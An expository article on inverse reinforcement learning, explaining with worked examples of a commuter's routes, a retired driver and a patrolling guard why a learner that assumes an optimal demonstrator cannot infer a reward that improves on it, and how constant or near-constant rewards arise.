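# Why inverse reinforcement learning from an optimal demonstrator cannot show how to beat the demonstrator

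## The setting: a demonstrator, an unknown reward and a learner

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. The answer is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every situation and action, with higher numbers for what the person prefers. This reverses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a designer supplies the reward function and a program learns, largely by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can.

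Every version of the problem has a *demonstrator*, the person, animal or machine whose behaviour is recorded, and a *learner*, the system that infers a reward from that record. In most applications, the learner then uses the reward to choose its own behaviour. Most papers call the demonstrator "the expert". That term is harmless when the demonstrator is good at the task, but awkward when asking whether the learner can outperform the demonstrator.

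### Where the problem came from, and its two uses

Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment, including its own body. Ng and Russell (2000) offered three algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two of them require knowing how the demonstrator would act in every situation. The third needs only a finite set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions, and these are usually the only data available.

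The abstract of *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the task as extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior". The word "optimal" is an important assumption, made before anyone has observed the demonstrator.

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind. One is to explain behaviour by working out what a natural system is trying to achieve. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) gives studies of animal behaviour as an example. Economists use a closely related method, dynamic discrete choice, which Rawat and Rust (2026) compare with inverse reinforcement learning in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One of their examples is a study of Danish car owners. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it, so there is little history from which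 to predict the effect of a cut. The study inferred owners' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists an adversarial use of prediction, a project that learned the preferences and route of guards on patrol in order to get past them.

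The other use is to train a learner, often called apprenticeship learning. People can do many tasks whose reward function they could not write down, and they find it easier to demonstrate such a task than to specify its reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, which involves trading off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, choice of lane and more. They remark that they can drive competently but would not trust themselves to state the weights. The best-known early success was in helicopter flight. Arora and Doshi recount that a learner inferred a pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight and used them to fly advanced manoeuvres with a real remote-controlled helicopter.

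Inferring the reward can help a learner in situations where copying the demonstrator's actions gives it no guidance. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing some example routes. If the robot only learns to turn right at a certain junction, it won't know what to do at a junction the demonstrator never visited. If it instead learns the preference for fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan its own route. One might also hope that a learner that understands the purpose behind the actions could pursue it more skilfully than the demonstrator, without repeating the demonstrator's mistakes.

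That hope applies only to the second use. A good explanation of someone's behaviour should reproduce it, including the bad habits, whereas a good apprentice should drop them. The same method is used for both purposes, though it is not obvious that it can serve both.

### Decision processes, policies and return

Nearly all of this work describes the demonstrator's situation as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a distribution $\rho$ over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$, and a reward function $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the classical problem, the learner knows all of these except $r$.

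A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$. "Always take the motorway" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin every morning to choose the route".

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 1 today, 0.9 tomorrow and about 0.35 in ten days. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, a reward of 1 every day forever has a finite discounted total, $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

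The *return* of a policy is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; \pi\right].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the random starting state, the random transitions and any randomness in the policy itself. The subscript $r$ is needed because a policy's return depends on the reward, and the same policy can have a high return under one reward and a low return under another. A policy is *optimal* under $r$ if no policy has a higher return under $r$. The finite problems considered here always have at least one optimal policy.

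How far a demonstrator falls short of the optimum is the *suboptimality gap*. Writing $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator's policy (the E is for "expert"),

$$\text{gap}_r(\pi_E) = \max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_E).$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the demonstrator is optimal under $r$. It is the largest improvement over the demonstrator that any policy could achieve under $r$. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) build their analysis on this quantity in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*.

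### Features and linear rewards

A reward function over thousands of states is too large an object to infer from a few demonstrations without some further structure. The usual structure is a short list of *features*, measurable aspects of a state and action on which the reward might depend. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the list of their values, each between 0 and 1. A *linear reward* is a weighted sum of them,

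$$r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a),$$

where the weight $w_i$ gives the importance of feature $i$. A weight can be negative, as one would expect for collisions. Abbeel and Ng also require the sizes of the weights to add up to no more than 1, which keeps the reward within bounds.

Abbeel and Ng point out that every reward function is linear if each pair of state and action has its own feature. Assuming linearity therefore restricts the reward only when the list of features is kept short. The learner can then never discover that the demonstrator cares about something that is not on the list.

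Linear rewards make the return very simple. Define the *feature expectations* of a policy as the discounted total of each feature that it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; \pi\right].$$

This is the formula for the return with $\phi$ in place of $r$. Because the weights are constants, they come out in front of the sum and the expectation, which leaves

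$$J_r(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

So for any given weights, a policy's return depends only on its $k$ feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same return, even if they drive quite differently.

The learner can estimate feature expectations by averaging over trajectories, without knowing the reward weights. Abbeel and Ng did this from two minutes of driving in a simulator. When the driver was told to be "nice", the feature expectation was 0.60 for the right-hand lane, 0.20 for the middle lane, 0.13 for the left lane and 0.07 for the strip beyond the right edge of the road, on a scale where the positions add up to 1. The value for collisions was zero, and it rose to 0.12 when the driver was told to hit as many cars as possible. Feature expectations therefore summarize how somebody drives without measuring whether the driving is good.

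### Three routes

A small example is enough to follow most of the argument. Each day, a driver chooses one of three routes to work. Each route has two features, a speed score and a safety score. The true reward weights them equally, with $w^* = (0.5,\ 0.5)$.

| Route | Speed | Safety | True value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

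The driver always takes C.

The driver's daily choice is a Markov decision process with one state (morning, at home) and three actions, each of which leads back to the same state the next day. The return of a policy that always takes the same route is therefore the route's daily value times $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are 5.5, 6.5 and 5.0. The factor of 10 is the same for all three, so it can be dropped and the routes compared by daily value. A driver who picks routes at random gets a weighted average of their values, which can't exceed the value of the best route in the mixture. For example, choosing between A and C with a fair coin gives average daily scores of (0.7, 0.35) and a true value of 0.525.

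Under the true reward, the driver's suboptimality gap is $0.65 - 0.50 = 0.15$ a day. Perhaps the driver learned the route years ago and has never tried B. Whatever the reason, the learner sees only the habit.

The driver example is closer to real applications than it looks. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used Google Maps data from 110 million trips to infer travellers' preferences among routes. Travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The project's reward function had 360 million parameters, compared with two for the driver's. They report an improvement of 16 to 24 per cent in "global route quality" and believe the project is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

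### Two yardsticks

Whether the learner beats the demonstrator depends on the reward used to judge them, and inverse reinforcement learning always involves two. The *true reward* is the actual standard of performance, which the learner does not know. The *inferred reward* is the one the learner selects because it fits the demonstrations. The learner can beat the demonstrator under one reward and do much worse than the demonstrator under the other.

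Suppose a learner has concluded that the driver's reward is speed alone, with weights (1, 0). Under this inferred reward, route A scores 0.9 and route C scores 0.5, so switching from C to A appears to gain 0.4. Under the true reward, the same switch gains only 0.05, a third of what switching to B would have gained. If the true weights had been (0, 1), all safety, the switch would have lost 0.3, but the learner would still have calculated a gain of 0.4. The learner can always compute a score on the inferred reward, but that score is useful only to the extent that the inferred reward resembles the true one.

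Researchers generally agree that a learner should be judged by the true reward. Abbeel and Ng measure their learner's performance on the demonstrator's unknown true reward, and stress that the learner may never recover that reward. Arora and Doshi recommend the same standard. Their preferred measure, the inverse learning error, is the size of the difference between the demonstrator's value and the learner's, both under the true reward. They reject comparing the learned reward directly with the true one, because rewards that differ in scale or by a constant lead to the same behaviour. They also reject counting the states where learner and demonstrator act differently, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. The inverse learning error ignores which of the two did better, so it would assign an error to a learner that outdid the demonstrator, just as it would to one that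 fell short. That makes sense if the demonstrator is already optimal, which Kim and colleagues note is the typical assumption in the field, but our driver is not optimal.

Very often, even the experimenters do not know the true reward. Nobody wrote one down for the simulated driving tests, so Abbeel and Ng say they cannot report how well the learner did by it. They could report only that its driving resembled the demonstrator's. Similarly, we cannot tell from the Google Maps percentage whether any recommended route was better for a traveller than the one that traveller would have chosen anyway, unless we know how the project measured route quality and against what baseline.

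The learner knows the three routes, their scores and the driver's habit of taking route C. Anyone reading the table would recommend B, which is both faster and safer than C, because they already know that speed and safety are good. The learner hasn't been told this, so as far as it knows, either weight could be negative, and it has to infer the weights from the driver's behaviour. That requires an assumption about how behaviour and reward are connected, as AIhub explains in general terms. The oldest such assumption is that the driver's policy is optimal under whatever reward the learner infers. Suppose the learner adopts this assumption, picks a reward that satisfies it and looks for the best route under that reward. Can it find one that scores higher than C, and would anything it finds give it a reason to recommend B to the driver?

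## The feasible reward set and the limit it sets

A demonstrator's policy is usually optimal under many different rewards, which researchers collectively call the *feasible reward set*. No reward in this set lets the learner beat the demonstrator, because the demonstrator's policy is already optimal under each of them.

### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The simplest case has a finite number of states, a reward that depends only on the state, and a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state. The names of actions are arbitrary, so we can call the demonstrator's action $a_1$ in every state. $a_1$ might mean "turn left" in one state and "brake" in another.

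With $n$ states, the reward $R$ is a column of $n$ numbers, one for each state. For each action $a$, $P_a$ is an $n \times n$ table whose row for state $s$ lists the probabilities of the next state after taking $a$ in $s$. $P_{a_1}$ therefore gives the demonstrator's transition probabilities. $V$ is a column of $n$ values, where $V(s)$ is the discounted reward that the demonstrator collects on average when starting from $s$.

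These values satisfy the *Bellman equation*, which splits the value of a state into today's reward and the discounted value of wherever the demonstrator will be tomorrow:

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V.$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})V = R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any column unchanged. Hence

$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

The inverse always exists when $\gamma$ is below 1. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as the series $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$. The $j$-th power of $P_{a_1}$ gives the probability that the demonstrator will be in each state after $j$ steps, so the inverse adds up all future visits to each state, discounting later ones.

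So far this only calculates what the demonstrator's policy is worth. To test whether it is optimal, suppose the demonstrator took some other action $a$ today and went back to the usual policy tomorrow. A policy is optimal from every state if and only if no such one-day departure pays in any state. Departing in state $s$ is worth $R(s)$ plus $\gamma$ times the entry for $s$ in $P_aV$. Not departing is worth $R(s)$ plus $\gamma$ times the same entry in $P_{a_1}V$. The reward $R(s)$ is the same on both sides and drops out, and so does $\gamma$ as long as it isn't zero. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, follows these steps to $P_{a_1}V \ge P_aV$. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

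$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The inequality must hold in every row, so with $k$ actions there are $n(k-1)$ inequalities. They require that in every state the demonstrator's action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action. Komanduru and Honorio note that this condition is necessary and sufficient.

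In a two-state example of Ng and Russell's condition, a retired driver spends each day either in town or at the coast, and each evening she decides where to spend the next day. She always picks town. Her value in town is $R(\text{town})/(1-\gamma)$, because she stays there for good. Her value at the coast is $R(\text{coast}) + \gamma R(\text{town})/(1-\gamma)$, because she leaves after a day. The difference between these values is $R(\text{town}) - R(\text{coast})$, so the condition reduces to $R(\text{town}) \ge R(\text{coast})$, whatever the discount factor. A learner watching her can conclude that she likes town at least as much as the coast, but not how much more she likes it or whether she likes either place.

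If the reward can also depend on the action, the immediate reward no longer cancels when actions are compared. The example of the commuter with three routes needs this more general version because it has only one state, and every route leads back to it. All the tables $P_a$ are therefore the same, so Ng and Russell's condition becomes $0 \ge 0$, and every reward that depends only on the state satisfies it.

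Metelli and colleagues found an explicit recipe for the general case, and *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version for tasks of fixed length. With discounting, the recipe is

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - A(s,a).$$

Here $V$ assigns any number to each state, and $A(s,a)$ is a penalty that is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and zero or positive for actions it never takes. These choices of $V$ and $A$ give exactly the rewards under which the demonstrator is optimal in every state.

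### Visits, and where the task starts

An equivalent way to describe the set is to count visits. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is a table of how much of its discounted time it spends in each state taking each action. Kim and colleagues define it as

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\} \;\middle|\; \pi\right],$$

where the symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1. A policy's return is then the reward for each pair of state and action, times the share of time spent on it, added up and divided by $1-\gamma$.

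The environment limits which tables are possible, since nobody can spend time at the coast without travelling there. The possible tables form a polytope $\Phi$, a solid with flat faces and corners. With $d_E$ for the demonstrator's table, a reward is feasible if

$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_E(s,a) \;\ge\; \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a) \quad \text{for every } d \text{ in } \Phi.$$

Geometrically, the reward is a direction, and the demonstrator must be at least as far along that direction as every other point of $\Phi$. For the commuter, $\Phi$ is a triangle with a corner for each route, and the commuter is at corner C. The inequalities that define the feasible reward set are linear in the reward. Kim and colleagues use this to write membership in the set as a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently even when it is large.

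Ng and Russell's condition requires the demonstrator to be optimal in every state, while the occupancy version requires only the highest return from the starting distribution. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) compare the two in *Offline Inverse RL*. The occupancy version's set contains every reward in Ng and Russell's set and usually some others, because it does not depend on what the demonstrator would do in states the demonstrator never reaches. If the demonstrator reaches every state, the two sets are the same.

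Suppose a second retired driver starts in town and would always stay wherever he was. His policy is optimal from the start whenever $R(\text{town}) \ge R(\text{coast})$. The stricter version also requires that staying at the coast be optimal if he were ever there, which means $R(\text{coast}) \ge R(\text{town})$. Only equal rewards satisfy both conditions. If the reward is 5 for town and 1 for the coast, driving home from the coast would beat his policy of staying there, but he is never at the coast, so this doesn't lower his return. Recordings of his life in town couldn't show what he would do at the coast, which is why Lazzati and colleagues prefer the version defined from the start. From here on, "feasible reward set" refers to that version. It is the larger of the two sets, so a limit that applies to all its members also applies to the stricter set.

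### The proof

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define the feasible reward set with a single equation:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi_E) = \left\{\, r \;:\; J_r(\pi_E) = \max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \,\right\}.$$

Take any reward $r$ in this set and any policy $\pi$. The return of $\pi$ cannot exceed the maximum, and by the definition of the set the maximum is the demonstrator's return. Therefore

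$$J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_E) \;\le\; \max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi_E) \;=\; 0.$$

That completes the proof. The middle expression is the suboptimality gap, and it is zero for every reward in the set.

A proof this short can look like a trick with definitions, so it helps to see the same thing happen inside a reward. Take a reward built by the recipe above and add it up along a trajectory. On average, the first step contributes $V(s_0) - \gamma V(s_1)$, the second contributes $\gamma V(s_1) - \gamma^2 V(s_2)$, and so on. Everything except $V(s_0)$ cancels, which leaves

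$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[V(s_0)] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; \pi\right].$$

The first term is the same for every policy, because the starting state doesn't depend on the policy. The second is the total penalty for actions the demonstrator doesn't take. This penalty is zero for the demonstrator and can't be negative for any other policy.

Since the gain is at most zero under each reward separately, the learner's way of dealing with its uncertainty about the reward makes no difference. A cautious learner, which judges each policy by the feasible reward least favourable to it, finds that copying the demonstrator gains exactly zero and nothing else gains more. An optimistic learner, which picks the most favourable reward, also finds a gain of at most zero. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior* $p$, a probability distribution over the rewards it considers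 possible. If these are all feasible, its expected gain is an average of numbers none of which is positive:

$$\int_{\mathcal{R}(\pi_E)} \left[J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_E)\right] p(r)\,dr \;\le\; 0.$$

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods for carrying behaviour over to new settings into the same three groups: best-case, worst-case and average-case. The differences matter in a new setting. In the demonstrator's own environment, all three share a solution, the demonstrator's policy, because that policy's gap is zero under every feasible reward. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that minimizing the average gap is equivalent to planning with a single reward, the average of all the feasible rewards. That average is also feasible, because a weighted average of rewards that all rank the demonstrator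 first also ranks the demonstrator first.

Better optimization doesn't help either, because a perfect optimizer finds a policy that only matches the demonstrator, and a weaker one may do worse. More recordings don't help because they only let the learner estimate the demonstrator's policy more accurately. With few recordings, a learner might misjudge that policy, choose a reward that fits the misjudged version, and appear to find an improvement on the real one. This apparent improvement is an estimation error that shrinks towards zero as recordings accumulate.

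The learner could also look for a more informative reward within the set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, describes one popular family of methods as choosing rewards that make the demonstrator "a clear winner". These methods maximize the demonstrator's lead over the next-best policy, so every alternative scores worse than the demonstrator under the chosen reward.

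### The three routes again

With linear rewards, the demonstrator is optimal if $w \cdot \mu(\pi_E) \ge w \cdot \mu(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$, a form that IISc also derives. For the commuter, this means that route C has to score at least as high as A and at least as high as B:

$$0.5w_1 + 0.5w_2 \ge 0.9w_1 + 0.2w_2, \qquad 0.5w_1 + 0.5w_2 \ge 0.6w_1 + 0.7w_2.$$

These simplify to $3w_2 \ge 4w_1$ and $w_1 \le -2w_2$. Policies that mix routes add no further conditions.

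If the weight on speed, $w_1$, were positive, the first inequality would require the weight on safety, $w_2$, to be positive and the second would require it to be negative, which is impossible. If $w_1$ is zero, $w_2$ must be zero too. So every nonzero weight vector that makes C optimal penalizes speed. The weight on safety can have either sign. If $w_1$ is $-1$, $w_2$ can be anything from $-4/3$ to $1/2$.

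| Weights (speed, safety) | Route A | Route B | Route C | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 1) | −2.5 | −1.1 | −1.0 | yes |
| (−2, 1) | −1.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | yes |
| (−3, −4) | −3.5 | −4.6 | −3.5 | yes |
| (0.5, 0.5), the true weights | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.50 | no |

A learner that settles on (−3, 1) has a consistent explanation of the driver's choice. It infers that the driver likes safety, dislikes speed three times as strongly, and accepts C's middling safety because C is the slowest road available. In fact, the driver likes speed, and the learner has interpreted a mistake as a preference for slowness. Under the inferred reward, the best route is C. The learner calculates that switching to B would lower the driver's reward by 0.1 a day, when it would actually raise it by 0.15.

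The second and third rows of the table contain ties. Under (−2, 1), routes B and C score the same, so a learner that optimizes this reward might return B and make the driver better off, but only by chance. Under (−3, −4), A ties with C. Switching to A would help the driver slightly under the true weights, but would do harm if safety were all that mattered. A policy that ties with the demonstrator under the inferred reward may be better or worse under the true one, and the learner can't tell which.

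Under the recipe, another policy ties with the demonstrator's if every action it takes, in every state it reaches, has a penalty of zero. If the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, and every other action has a positive penalty, then the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one, as *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes. If the demonstrator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, neither action can have a penalty, so always taking either one does as well as mixing them. If the demonstrator took every action in every state, no action could have a penalty, and every policy would tie.

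### Two premises and a circle

The argument needs only two premises:

1. The learner accepts a reward only if the demonstrator's policy is optimal under it in the given environment.
2. The learner then compares policies, including the demonstrator's, using a reward it has accepted, in the same environment.

So the learner finds no policy better than the demonstrator. Neither premise depends on the true reward or on how good the demonstrator is. If the driver is optimal, the true reward is in the set and no improvement is possible. If the driver is making a mistake, a better route exists, but the true reward is outside the set. In both cases the learner calculates that the best possible gain is zero, as it would for any driver, because it assumed from the start that the demonstrator was optimal. The result is therefore no evidence of the driver's skill.

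Researchers who design these methods often treat the first premise as the goal. Komanduru and Honorio study how many observations a learner needs to estimate the transition probabilities and return a reward under which the demonstrator is optimal. When some reward makes the demonstrator strictly better than the alternatives, the number grows roughly as $n^2 \log(nk)$. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), which presents a method for learning from recorded data, includes a theorem that the demonstrator has the highest expected return of all policies under the learned reward. This guarantee makes sense for a method meant to explain or imitate behavior, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) says that, by design, the learner is not generally meant to outperform the demonstrator. But the theorem also rules out using the learned reward to find a better policy in the same environment.

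### The reward that pays for copying

When rewards depend only on the state, the first premise can sometimes be tested. If somebody behaves foolishly enough, there may be no sensible reward that makes the behaviour optimal, and the learner would have to conclude that it was watching a mistake. For the driver who stays wherever he is, requiring optimality in every state left only equal rewards for town and coast, which do not explain why he stays.

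When rewards can depend on the action too, even this check disappears. For any deterministic demonstrator, define

$$r_{\text{copy}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi_E(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The demonstrator earns 1 at every step, the maximum possible, for a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Any policy that departs from the demonstrator in a state it reaches earns less. So this reward is in the feasible set in every environment, and it is not constant as long as some state offers more than one action. For example, a chess player who resigns on the first move of every game plays optimally under a reward for resigning on the first move.

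Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use this reward in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* to show that any deterministic policy is consistent with an agent who picks the most rewarding action at each moment. Behaviour alone therefore can't refute the assumption that a demonstrator is optimal. Lazzati and colleagues give a version that assigns 0 to the demonstrator's actions and −1 to all others, which is an easy way to produce at least one feasible reward from recorded actions.

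A learner can arrive at a reward for simply taking route C without looking for one, even though drivers don't seem likely to take C for its own sake. Lazzati and Metelli calculated the average of the feasible rewards under a prior designed not to favour any deterministic policy in advance. After rescaling, which doesn't change how the reward ranks policies, the average is 1 for the demonstrator's action and 0 for every other action, in every state that the demonstrator visits. The commuter's case shows why. If all we know about the three routes is that C is at least as good as the others, then A and B have the same average score by symmetry and C has a higher one, so the average is a reward for copying the driver. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in the original environment, a policy that is optimal under this average is also optimal under the true reward, provided that the demonstrator was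 optimal.

Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, analyses the copying reward as a practical algorithm, which earlier researchers had proposed without a guarantee. The learner receives 1 for any combination of state and action that appears in the recordings and 0 for anything else, and an ordinary reinforcement learning program trains on this reward. Ciosek proves that with enough recordings of a deterministic demonstrator, the learner is very likely to behave almost exactly like the demonstrator. Its average true reward per step is then at most slightly below the demonstrator's, whatever the true reward is, but it can't be much higher either. The guarantee doesn't extend to demonstrators who act at random, because any fixed reward has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, and a learner that returned this policy wouldn't reproduce the randomness.

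A learner can infer the copying reward only if its reward class includes it. The commuter's two weights can't express it, because routes A and B both score zero only if both weights are zero. A smaller reward class can therefore fit a demonstrator's behaviour badly. If the weights on speed and safety also can't be negative, the only weights consistent with the driver's habit of taking C are (0, 0), which make all three routes equally good.

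## Degenerate and near-degenerate rewards

A *degenerate reward* is one under which every policy is optimal, such as the reward with weights (0, 0). The feasible reward set contains degenerate rewards no matter how good or bad the demonstrator is.

### Rewards that rank nothing

Suppose a reward function gives the same reward $c$ for every state and action. Every policy then has a return of $c/(1-\gamma)$, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Every constant reward, including zero, is therefore feasible, even though it also makes steering a car into a wall optimal.

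Ng and Russell call degeneracy "a key issue" in the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, but they use the word more broadly, to mean that many rewards make the same policy optimal. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use it in the sense meant here in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*. They object that degenerate rewards fail to separate the demonstrator's policy from any other.

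Excluding the zero reward doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues (2026) require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. This rules out the zero reward but still allows a constant reward that gives every pair the same positive value. They warn that a solver may return such a reward, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties.

A planner given a constant reward can return any policy. In the commuter example, a planner that breaks ties in alphabetical order returns route A, and one that breaks them in reverse order returns route C. A planner that happened to return route B would save the commuter 0.15 a day under the true reward, but the saving would come from how the planner broke the tie, not from the demonstrations.

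### When nothing else fits

The feasible set usually contains other rewards as well, but sometimes constants are all there is. Imagine a guard with two posts, a front gate and a back gate. Every hour the guard can stay or switch, and this guard always switches. Suppose the reward depends only on the post, with $x$ for an hour at the front and $y$ for an hour at the back. The values of the two posts are

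$$V(\text{front}) = \frac{x + \gamma y}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad V(\text{back}) = \frac{y + \gamma x}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Switching is optimal at the front gate only if $V(\text{back}) \ge V(\text{front})$, and at the back gate only if $V(\text{front}) \ge V(\text{back})$, so the two values must be equal. Their difference is $(x-y)/(1+\gamma)$, so $x = y$. If one gate were worth more, the guard would do better to go there and stay. This assumes that $\gamma$ is above zero, because if the future doesn't count, it doesn't matter where the guard goes next.

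Now suppose the front gate is actually worth 1 an hour and the back gate 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Starting at the front, the guard earns about 5.3 by switching between gates but could earn 10 by staying there. A learner that assumes the guard is optimal still calculates that no improvement is possible.

The guard's patrolling makes sense if a gate becomes less safe the longer it goes unchecked. The reward then depends on the time since the last visit, which the two-state description leaves out. A learner that finds only constant rewards can't tell whether the guard is foolish or the description is too crude. If it lets rewards depend on actions, it can also explain the guard's behaviour with a reward for switching, which is the same as a reward for copying the guard.

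*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) discusses the same collapse in behavioural experiments with a series of subgoals. If a subject goes left for one goal and right for the next, there may be no single reward that explains the whole recording, and Ng and Russell's method is then likely to return zero. Zhu and colleagues split the recording wherever the goal changes and infer a separate reward for each piece. They tested this on a simulated snake that chased a moving reward around a 48 × 48 grid. The reward moved 48 times in 2,022 actions, and the inferred locations matched the true ones exactly, although the method was given the time of each change. The inferred rewards explain the snake's behaviour much better than a zero reward does. Within each piece, however, the method still assumes that the snake is optimal, so it can't find a better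 way to chase the reward.

If the weights can't be negative, only (0, 0) makes the commuter's choice of route C optimal, because route B is both faster and safer, and a positive weight on either speed or safety puts B ahead. The restriction on the weights was correct, and on its own it shows that B is at least as good as C. Combined with the false assumption that the commuter is optimal, it leaves a reward that scores the two routes equally.

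If the learner also requires the weights to add up to 1, the solver reports that no weights satisfy all the conditions. This is more useful than (0, 0), which looks like an answer and hides the conflict between the reward class and the assumption that the driver is optimal.

Gaps in the recordings can have the same effect. Suppose the learner has only seen the retired driver stay in town, and needs rewards that are certain to make his policy optimal in every state. It must then reward town and coast equally, because he might stay at the coast too. Lazzati and colleagues prove more generally, for tasks of fixed length, that if the recordings miss at least one state at every stage, all rewards certain to make the demonstrator's policy optimal in every state are "almost-constant". They conclude that the stricter feasible set, which requires optimality in every state, is not an interesting target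 for learning.

### Nearly constant rewards

A reward that varies only slightly does rank policies, but the ranking may be too faint to use. Suppose every reward lies between $m$ and $m+\delta$. Then every policy's return lies between $m/(1-\gamma)$ and $(m+\delta)/(1-\gamma)$, so for any two policies

$$\left|J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi')\right| \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Planning programs often stop when they find a policy whose return is within some tolerance of the best. If the tolerance is at least $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, every policy qualifies, and the program may output any of them.

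Suppose, for example, that the commuter's inferred weights are (−0.0003, 0.0001). Routes A, B and C then score −0.00025, −0.00011 and −0.00010 a day, so C is the best. The scores span 0.00015, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ no two policies differ in return by more than 0.0015. A planner with a tolerance of 0.01 could therefore return any of the three. If it returns B, the commuter gains under the true reward, but the inferred reward is no evidence for the change, because it ranks B slightly below C. The planner can return B only because the difference is within its tolerance.

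Multiplying these weights by 10,000 gives (−3, 1), which ranks the policies in the same order. But the same tolerance is now fine enough to single out C. Whether a reward counts as nearly degenerate therefore depends on the tolerance as well as on the reward.

Rescaling doesn't help when the reward contains errors, because it enlarges the errors too. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if no entry of an estimated reward is off by more than $e$, the best achievable return is off by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The same bound holds for the return of any single policy, so the difference between two policies' returns can be off by up to twice as much. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and errors of 0.001, an apparent gain of 0.2 could be entirely due to error.

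With limited recordings, the 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues also accepts rewards under which the demonstrator falls slightly short of the optimum. Suppose the learner allows a shortfall of 0.01 in return, again with $\gamma = 0.9$. By the bound above, any reward that varies by no more than 0.001 is acceptable, whatever the demonstrator did. One such reward is 0.001 for route B and zero for the others. Under it, the learner calculates that switching from C to B gains 0.01, an apparent improvement on the demonstrator. But a reward of 0.001 for route A and zero for the others is equally acceptable, and under that reward switching to A gains the same amount. The apparent gain comes from the allowed shortfall, and the recordings favour neither route.

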